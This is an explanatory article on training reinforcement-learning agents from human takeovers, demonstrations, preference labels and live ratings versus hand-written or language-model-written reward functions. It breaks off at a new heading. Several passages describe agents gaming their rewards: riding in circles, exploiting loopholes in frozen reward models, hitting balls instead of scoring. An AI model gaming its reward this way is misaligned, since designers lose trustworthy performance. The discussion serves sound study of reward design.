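# Learning from human intervention and demonstration in reinforcement learning, compared with reward engineering

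## The signals an agent can learn from, and what learning faster means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and receiving feedback on the results. In the standard form, an engineer writes a formula beforehand, called the reward function, that scores every step. Writing and tuning this formula until the agent behaves as it should is called reward engineering. People can also teach an agent more directly by comparing recordings of its behaviour, performing the task themselves while a computer logs what they do, or watching the agent and taking over the controls when it goes wrong. Most experiments with these methods use simulated cars or robot arms. Several groups report that agents learn faster when people take over the controls, though how far that holds depends partly on what the groups count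 when they measure speed.

### States, actions and values

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training self-driving cars, motivates its method with the example of a driving-school car, where a learner drives and an instructor sits in the passenger seat. The example illustrates the whole subject if the learner is a software agent. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the car ahead. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as setting a steering angle and a pressure on the brake. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The reward function r(s, a) gives a number to action a in state s, perhaps a small positive one for progress along the route and a large negative one for a collision.

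A single step matters less than where it leads. The *return* adds up the rewards from now on and gives the later ones less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The *action value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

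The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Control engineers usually write the same problem in terms of costs and minimize the total. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). Researchers working on driving use both conventions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the discount factor, γ, with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down, and the only reward is 1 for leaving by the lower exit. With γ = 0.9, a move down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. With γ = 0, only the move through the lower exit has any value. With γ = 1, moving up from the middle square is worth the same as moving down, because the agent can turn round and reach the lower exit later, so it can't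 use the values to choose between the two moves.

An agent that starts without these values can learn them from experience. After each step, the method known as Q-learning applies this update:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

Here s′ is the new state, b is any action available there, and η is a step size between 0 and 1. The update mixes the old estimate with a fresh one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. A larger η gives the fresh estimate more weight. In Murphy's corridor, with every value at zero and η = 1, the first trip to the lower exit changes only the value of the last move, to 1. The second trip raises the middle square to 0.9, and the third raises the top square to 0.81, so the reward's effect moves back one square per trip. One reason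 for wanting a person in the car is that a driving agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long route has the same problem on a far larger scale, and must first reach the destination by chance.

Finding the maximum in the update is easy when the only actions are up and down. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so many driving and robot methods use two neural networks. The *critic* estimates action values. The *actor* is the policy, which outputs an action and is trained to shift towards actions that the critic scores higher. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the critic's scores, and some methods that learn from takeovers change what the critic learns.

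The update uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of who chose the action the car took. This makes the method *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions someone else chose, such as a human teacher. Off-policy methods usually store experience in a *replay buffer*, which holds the state, action, reward and next state for each past step. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so each step can be used many times, and each batch mixes moments that are far apart in time, which steadies the learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists demonstrations among the sources that Q-learning can use, and *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes systems that pass human corrections to an off-policy learner while the robot is still practising.

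This freedom has limits. Q-learning reliably reaches the right values when they fit in a table and the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. An instructor's driving contains hardly any bad actions, so it leaves most of that table empty. When an approximating function replaces the table, off-policy data can make the estimates diverge. Murphy gives a seven-state example in which every reward is zero, so the correct values are all zero, yet the fitted parameters grow without limit.

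### Four ways to teach the driver

Writing a reward function is also a form of human teaching, done in advance. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) places it in the development phase, and places feedback, advice, preferences and demonstrations in the learning phase. In the driving school, the instructor stays at home and leaves a scoring device on the dashboard. The agent does all the driving, and the log records each state, action, reward and next state. Nobody can prevent an accident, so the agent learns that collisions are bad by having them. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained three standard algorithms on the reward function of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, for a million steps each. The algorithms' average crash counts during training ranged from about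 1,700 to 24,000. Three algorithms that also received an explicit safety cost still crashed 1,800 times or more.

With *preference labels*, the instructor watches recordings of two of the agent's drives and marks the better one. The agent again does all the driving, and the log holds the two recordings and the choice. The instructor judges the drives after they end, so cannot intervene in them, but needs little skill. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, points out that people can evaluate behaviour they could not perform if they understand the goal. For example, nobody can make a simulated six-legged robot walk by setting the torque at each joint, but most people can tell which of two walks looks better.

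In a *demonstration*, the instructor drives instead of the agent, and the log pairs each state with the instructor's action. The agent cannot cause an accident during the recording because it controls nothing. The danger comes later, when it drives alone and meets situations that the recordings do not cover. Goecks notes that demonstrations usually take place offline, so the agent cannot be corrected at that point. Goecks also notes that they put the heaviest burden on the person, who has to repeat the task until the recordings cover enough situations.

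In a *takeover*, also called an intervention, the agent drives and the instructor has a second set of controls. In the system that Peng and colleagues built, the person presses a button to take over. While the button is down, the car obeys the human, but the computer goes on calculating what the agent would have done and stores both actions. If $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, the action that reaches the car is

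$$a = I\,a_{\text{human}} + (1-I)\,a_{\text{agent}}$$

Suppose the agent is driving straight toward a parked van and the instructor steers left. The log records the state, the agent's action ("straight"), the instructor's action ("left") and the next state. This step provides both a demonstration and a rejected action. The timing of the takeover provides further information, usually called implicit feedback. The log does not show what would have happened if the car had gone straight. The instructor's action is also not always a good one, and *OHP-RL* cites recent work that treats human interventions as possibly suboptimal.

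An instructor who sees an accident coming in time can prevent it. In the MetaDrive experiments, the takeover methods had between 52 and 130 crashes during training, compared with the thousands above, but most of that gap comes from shorter training. Peng and colleagues' own method crashed about 77 times in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 times per thousand steps. TD3, the standard algorithm with the fewest crashes, averaged 1.7 per thousand over its million steps. That average includes a long stretch after TD3 had learned to drive, so a comparison of the first 40,000 steps would probably favour takeovers. Still, the published totals are not enough to conclude that human control made each step safer.

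Peng and colleagues call human involvement *active* when the person can change what happens during the run, and *passive* when the person only judges or advises. Takeovers are active and preference labels are passive. A demonstration recorded in advance fits neither label well, since the person has full control during the recording but none once the agent drives. Peng and colleagues also count it as passive when a robot asks for help because its uncertainty estimate is high, even though the person then takes the controls. Their reason is that a passenger in a car that works this way has no protection against mistakes the system makes while it is confident. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes a spectrum from agents that query people to setups in which people decide when to step in.

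### Faster by which clock

*Convergence speed* is how much experience, human effort or time an agent needs before its performance stops improving. The term is ambiguous without a unit, and at least four units are in use.

*Environment steps* count every action in the simulator or on the road, whether the person or the agent chose it. "Sample efficiency" in papers usually refers to this count. *Steps under human control* are the environment steps taken while the person was driving. *Hours of human attention* also include time spent judging recordings, tuning a reward function, or watching without intervening. *Wall-clock time* runs from the start of training to the end, including computation.

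These measures can differ widely. Peng and colleagues trained an agent to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 20,000 environment steps. The human controlled 1,200 of them (6 per cent), or roughly one minute of the 16-minute session. But the method assumes that the person stays attentive throughout, so it took up all 16 minutes of their attention. Training in fewer steps also need not mean finishing earlier. Murphy describes a method that updates its value estimates many times for each environment step and calls this critical for sample efficiency, but the extra updates take computing time.

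The figures below are invented for illustration and describe three ways to train the same simulated driver. The simulator runs at 10 steps per second when a person takes part and 1,000 otherwise.

| Method | Environment steps | Steps under human control | Human attention | Wall-clock time | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 36,000 | 6,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 85% |
| Demonstrations | 18,000 | 18,000 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes, including an hour of computation | 60% |
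| Reward function | 1,800,000 | 0 | 5 hours, all before training | 30 minutes | 90% |

An agent learning from takeovers needs one-fiftieth as many environment steps as one learning from a reward function, but takes twice as long by the clock. Takeovers require a fifth as much human attention as the reward function. Demonstrations require even less, but produce the worst driver of the three. A real car cannot run faster than real time, so at ten steps a second the reward-function agent's 1.8 million steps would take 50 hours, and learning from takeovers would be faster by the clock.

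Final performance needs its own column because an agent can stop improving early at a poor level. By the definition above, an agent that stalls at 40 per cent success after 10,000 steps has converged faster than one that climbs to 90 per cent over 50,000. Peng and colleagues saw something similar in CARLA, another driving simulator, when they compared their method with HACO, an earlier takeover method. Both ran for 24,000 steps. HACO needed fewer steps under human control (4,800 against 6,600), but its agent completed 40 per cent of test drives, against 73 per cent for theirs. The size of the difference is uncertain because the HACO figure appears to come from a single run; the paper reports a spread for repeated trials but gives none here.

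Published step counts also need careful interpretation because many are training budgets. In MetaDrive, the algorithms that learned from a reward function had a budget of a million steps, while the takeover methods had between 40,000 and 51,000. We can't divide one figure by the other to compare how many steps each method needed to reach the same standard of driving.

Claims about learning speed in this field often omit the unit. Goecks writes that learning from interventions converges more slowly than learning from demonstrations, because the agent needs more exploration to discover good behaviour. Huang and colleagues credit two mechanisms, "explicit" and "implicit" intervention, with improving convergence speed. Neither statement specifies whether speed is measured in steps, human attention or hours, so both could be true.

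The word "implicit" is confusing because authors use it for unrelated things. Implicit feedback is what a learner can infer from whether and when a person takes over. Huang and colleagues' implicit intervention is a penalty computed from the predicted disturbance to the traffic behind, and involves no human action. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), implicit communication goes from the robot to the person, who finds out what the robot has learned by watching it improve.

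## Writing a reward function and learning by trial and error

### From a wish to a formula

A designer who wants a car to "drive well" has to turn that wish into a number for every step, and must first decide what counts as good driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. The designer then has to measure each of these and combine them, usually by giving each one a weight and adding them up. A very small reward function for a 10-kilometre route might be

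$$r = 10\,d - 20\,c$$

where d is the distance in kilometres that the car advances during the step, and c is 1 if it collides with something and 0 otherwise. A complete trip without an accident earns 100 points. The formula has no term for comfort, so an agent trained on it has no reason to brake gently.

The agent starts by steering nearly at random and can improve through Q-learning. Many robot experiments instead use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which collects a batch of the agent's own runs and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Because it then discards the batch and collects a new one, it needs a lot of simulated experience.

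When training ends, the designer watches the result. If the car follows others too closely, the designer adds a term for distance to the reward function and trains the car again. Much of reward engineering consists of repeating this loop.

### A reward at the end of a long chain

The simplest option is to reward only the outcome, with 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a *sparse* reward. The formula is hard to get wrong, but the agent may take a very long time to earn its first point.

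Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each. One action is correct, and the other sends the agent back to the start. The agent receives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row. If it chooses at random, the chance of success on any attempt is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

It therefore needs a little over a million attempts on average. Most attempts end after a step or two, so this comes to about 2.1 million environment steps. Even after a million attempts, there is a 39 per cent chance that the agent has never received the reward. Until it does, Q-learning's value estimates stay at zero and the policy does not improve.

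A person who knows the sequence can demonstrate it in 20 steps. The example favours demonstrations because the chain never varies, so a learner that copies the sequence perfectly needs to know nothing else. A designer who knows the sequence could also write it into the reward function by adding a small reward for each correct action. An agent that learned immediately from each mistake would then make ten wrong choices on average and succeed on about the eleventh attempt. Most of the reduction in trial and error comes from the person's knowledge, which either demonstrations or the reward function can convey.

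### Reward shaping and its theorem

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called *reward shaping*. It is risky because the agent maximizes the total reward, including these additions. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example with a bicycle on a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move along the row towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point every two moves. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more than it would by finishing, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

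Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each move:

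$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. By the theorem, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward R. The designer could set the potentials on the bicycle's row to 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move then earns a bonus of 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before shaping.

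To see why this works in general, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The last one disappears too if the designer gives the finishing state a potential of zero. In a discounted task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as T grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run began and on nothing the agent did afterwards. The action values therefore change in a simple way:

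$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{original}}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

If turning left was worth 12 and turning right 9 in a state with potential 5, they are worth 7 and 4 after shaping, and left is still better. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, so shaping of this kind also preserves policies that are nearly optimal. The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

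The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies it and has no effect, and a potential that is higher in bad states can slow the agent down. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the agent can then identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. But a designer who had those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. For a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves the agent needs.

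In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose action values start higher by the potential. Safe shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent a better initial estimate of its action values.

### How well people design rewards

Few of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used this protection. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied ten papers in detail, including eight of the 13, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

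The team also compared how each reward function scores two drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Under the formula at the start of this section, the crash earns 50 points for progress and loses 20, for a total of 30, while the parked car earns nothing. Seven of the nine reward functions the team could test also wrongly scored the crash higher.

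Raising the penalty to 200 points puts the two drives in the right order, since the crash now scores −150. But a car that completes 60 per cent of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest averages zero, the same as a parked car, so any car that crashes on fewer than 40 per cent of its trips scores higher than a parked one. The penalty on this route would have to be 10 million points for the parked car to score higher whenever crashes are more frequent than one per million kilometres.

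Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published reward functions. Even the strictest allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real road safety is the wrong standard. Mild penalties also have a practical purpose, because an agent that crashes on almost every trip early in training may learn from a huge penalty that it should never move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training.

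Designers usually find their weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 22 of them (92 per cent) had tuned their latest reward function this way. They also asked whether the agent had behaved suboptimally. Four practitioners had seen nothing suboptimal, which leaves at most 20 (83 per cent) who had, and some of those blamed the learning algorithm or its settings and changed them instead of the reward. These answers do not support the claim, often made in later papers, that 89 per cent called their rewards suboptimal.

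The same team gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward function for a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10 per cent chance at each step. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Sixteen participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward function under which the best policy failed the task in at least one layout.

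The usual cause was that people ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. When food and water are nine moves apart, a successful trip earns about 2.7 points on the way to the food and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. The trip earns less than 4 points in 28 steps, while staying at the water earns 8.4.

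Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well with one learning algorithm can fail with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. One reward function scored about 232,000 with one deep-learning algorithm and 107 with another. So when a takeover method beats several algorithms trained on a simulator's standard reward, as in Peng and colleagues' MetaDrive experiments, some of those algorithms may have done badly because the reward was tuned for a different algorithm.

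These results come from one tiny task, and three of the authors also worked on the driving review. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) is more favourable to shaping. Its 51 participants were 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers. In one experiment, 16 students had 45 minutes to write a shaping function for Pursuit, a game in which two predators chase a prey on a grid. Fifteen of the 16 functions beat the unshaped learner. Averaged over all of training, the shaped agents took 45 turns to catch the prey, compared with 144 without shaping. By the end of training, they took 25 turns, compared with 36. Most students had simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey.

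Shaping also did better than the other two aids in the Pursuit experiment. The learner averaged 110 turns during training when the same students told it which situations to treat as similar, and 132 when they simplified the game's description by grouping states together.

The video game Mario was much harder. Another 16 students had the same 45 minutes, and 11 of their shaping functions failed to beat the unshaped learner. Moving towards the princess is a poor guide when there are gaps and enemies on the way, and each test took the students up to half a minute. An expert with no time limit spent about two hours on a shaping function and beat the unshaped learner. The expert reported that further work after the first or second attempt made the functions worse.

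Designers have little help finding such faults before training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It also describes some of those checks as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Rewards written by language models

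Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this loop. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asked it to write 16 reward functions as short programs. The system trained an agent on each one and measured how well the agent did. It then gave GPT-4 the best program, with a summary of how the value of each reward term had changed during training, and asked for 16 new versions. Each search consisted of five such rounds, and the team ran five searches per task, training up to 400 agents. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

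Because the reward is a program, a person can read it. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) lists this as an advantage, along with efficient training, since the agent does not have to query the language model at every step. For example, Ma and colleagues print a reward for turning an object in a robot hand that includes a penalty for spinning it too fast. The penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks almost to zero as the object spins faster, so it does little to discourage high speeds. A person can spot this in a few lines of code but would struggle to find it if the reward were a neural network.

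Later systems are designed to keep more of what is learned in each round. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that directly generated rewards often contain coding errors or fail to capture the goal of the task. Their system keeps a library of separate reward terms and gives more weight to those that rose and fell with the agent's performance during training. If a new round does much worse than the best so far, the system restores the earlier library. On 17 simulated tasks, it beat earlier methods by 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation.

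Both systems still need a person to supply a program that measures success. That is easy when a simulator can check whether a cup has turned 180 degrees. Developers of language models use similar automatic checks as rewards, such as running tests on the code a model writes or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. These checks save people from judging each attempt, but they give the learner the same sparse signal as the 20-step chain. On its 20 two-handed tasks, *Eureka* started from such a pass-or-fail check and used the language model to build a more informative reward around it.

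Some goals are hard to check with a program. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that is meant to trot but could earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind ones. Their system shows videos of each trained agent to a second AI model, which describes what looks wrong. It also records every reward tried so that it can return to an earlier version. The team reran five older methods with the same newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives each method's score, as a percentage, for moving the robot's legs in the requested pattern. The scoring differs between movements, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

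| Requested movement | Eureka | Best of four other older methods | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| Canter | 0.8 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Sideways crab crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 47.7 |
| Spider creep | 1.0 | 54.4 | 35.5 |

A stronger language model did not fix the poor results of *Eureka*'s method on the last three movements. ROOT did not get the top score on those three either, though human judges preferred its results to those of the older methods in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons. ROOT's average score there fell from 51 to 11 per cent without the record of past attempts, and to 2 per cent when the team also removed the video feedback. The reported error margins come from repeated tests of one chosen agent, not from repeated searches, so another search could give rather different scores.

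These systems save people most of the coding and tuning, and ROOT also needs no hand-written measure of success during the search. But they use more computation. ROOT trains every candidate from scratch, for 20 million to 98 million environment steps depending on the task. People still have to describe what they want, provide a simulator that resembles the real world closely enough, and notice when the final agent has learned the wrong thing.

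### What a correct reward offers

The main argument for writing a reward function is that the agent's skill is not limited by a teacher's. Huang and colleagues, who wanted to avoid hand-written driving rewards, accept that an agent that only imitates is unlikely to outperform the person it copies. It will take a slow route if its instructor always does, whereas an agent rewarded for arriving safely and quickly can discover a better route that nobody has shown it. Ma and colleagues used a *Eureka* reward and a series of progressively harder exercises to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen rapidly, a task they describe as previously infeasible with hand-written rewards.

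Policies trained with rewards can also behave well outside the simulator. Sadikoglu and colleagues tested their trotting policy on a real four-legged robot against the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. Over seven or eight trials each, their policy had the steadiest rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs, but the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving those legs at the same moment.

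The other advantage is that nobody has to supervise each step. The agent can practise overnight or in thousands of simulations at once, and the designer can use the same reward function to train a different algorithm, although Booth and colleagues' results show that it may need retuning. The designer also doesn't have to write the whole function, since some methods fit a reward to people's comparisons of behaviour and others subtract points whenever a person has to take over. Unsupervised practice in a simulator requires only computation, but on a real road it also causes crashes.

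## Learning from people's judgements: preference labels and ratings

People can often recognize good driving even when they cannot write a formula for it. In preference learning, people compare recordings of the agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The agent then learns from this function by trial and error, as it would from a hand-written one.

### From choices to a reward function

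Researchers had trained agents from comparisons before, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on. A computer records an agent acting in a simulator and shows a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the *reward model* scores every step, and training adjusts the scores to fit the person's choices. Meanwhile, the agent's policy learns to maximize those scores, which produces new behaviour and new clips to compare.

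The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

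Suppose that in clip A the car keeps its distance from the car ahead, and in clip B it follows too closely. Each clip has three steps. The reward model, still poorly trained, scores A's steps 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and B's steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The totals are 1.5 and 2.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 27 per cent. The person picks A. Training tries to reduce the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice:

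$$-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$$

It raises every score in A and lowers every score in B, in proportion to how wrong the prediction was (1 − 0.27 = 0.73). With a step size of 0.2, each score moves by about 0.15. The totals become 1.94 and 2.06, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 47 per cent. If the person had picked B, as predicted, each score would have moved by only 0.05.

The example treats the six scores as separate numbers. A real reward model computes them all from shared weights, so one label also changes the scores of similar situations. This is how a few hundred labels can guide an agent through millions of steps. But the label does not identify which moment in clip B was bad, and the model needs many comparisons to learn that.

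Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The model can learn the difference only from other pairs that link the two values. People also make mistakes, so both teams assume that one answer in ten is random and replace P with 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from a single mistaken label to about 3, however confident the model was.

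### What the labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough for the agent to nearly match one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, but the people labelling the clips had rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

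The team then taught behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give. A car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 labels to stay level with the traffic.

The contractors who labelled most of the clips took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. This reduces the human attention needed, but the agent still needs many environment steps because it has to practise as it would with any other reward function. It took 4 million frames of the game to learn to drive level with the traffic.

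People also have to keep providing labels throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

### How much information a label carries

An answer to a question with two equally likely options carries one bit of information. If one option is more likely, the answer carries less on average. In the example above, where the odds were 27 to 73, the average was 0.84 bits. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

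A demonstration consists of many choices. The Atari games in the study by Ibarz and colleagues have 18 possible actions, so each choice can provide up to log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits, of information. The player makes 15 choices a second, which gives a maximum of about 225,000 bits for an hour of play. An hour of labelling produces 750 labels by the team's estimate, and so at most 750 bits if each label is a choice between two answers. The real gap is much smaller, since a player running left will probably still be running left a fifteenth of a second later, and many actions make no difference to the result. But even if 99 per cent of the demonstration were redundant, it would still provide about three times the maximum information from the labels.

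Researchers have found ways to learn more from the time people spend judging. In an expert evaluation for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an interface for comparing groups of clips yielded 86.7 per cent more preferences than one that showed them in pairs. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time a person takes to choose as a signal, in addition to the choice itself.

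Ibarz and colleagues combined labels with demonstrations. On nine Atari games, their agent first learned to copy recordings of an expert player, then trained with a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 labels. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, labels alone produced no progress because rewards are sparse and the early clips contained no behaviour worth preferring. Demonstrations got the agent past this stage. Across the experiments, they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

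The labels also helped. With only about 1,000 of them, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also outplayed people at Pong and Enduro. The expert had lost at Pong by an average of eight points, so even a perfect imitator would have lost. In Enduro, the demonstrations made the agent worse.

Most of these labels came from a program that compared the clips by their true game score. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse in three games. People mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs and sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong, they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. A reward function learned from people can therefore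 have the same kind of fault as one that a designer writes badly.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models without further labels. In three games, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. When people kept labelling during training, the problem did not last, because they could mark down the exploits as they appeared.

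### Rating the agent as it acts

A person can also watch the agent live and rate each action as good or bad. In TAMER, an early example, a program learns to predict the ratings and uses the predictions as a reward. Its successor, Deep TAMER, uses neural networks and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future ratings, so the person has to consider where an action leads when rating it. COACH is designed to handle changes in people's standards. A driving instructor, for example, may praise a learner for staying in the lane on the first day but not a week later. COACH therefore treats a rating as a judgement of how much better the action was than what the agent usually does.

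Live ratings arrive late because people take time to react. If a car makes ten decisions a second and the instructor reacts after one second, the rating refers to a decision ten steps back. Deep TAMER spreads each rating over the actions taken between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) object in *GUIDE* that such time windows need a lot of tuning and differ between studies. In their system, the person continuously moves a mouse up and down a scale, so every step has a rating, and the computer shifts all the ratings back by a fixed delay. After trying the system themselves, the team chose a delay of two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games.

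The computer adds each human rating to the task's own reward. This is a form of reward shaping, but human ratings need not have the potential-based form that guarantees shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent could in principle learn to collect high ratings without finishing the task. A second network learns to imitate the person's ratings and provides them when the person stops.

Fifty people with no training in the method each rated agents for ten minutes per game, and the agents then trained for ten more minutes on ratings generated to imitate theirs. In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without human ratings, and they reached that algorithm's final level in half the wall-clock time. In the bowling game there was little difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on a detailed hand-written reward,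 which they describe as an upper bound for their method. The 15 people who did best on tests of skills such as mental rotation trained agents that came closer to this bound than the average participant's did. In these games, live ratings were therefore mainly useful where nobody had engineered a detailed reward.

### Comparing kinds of feedback

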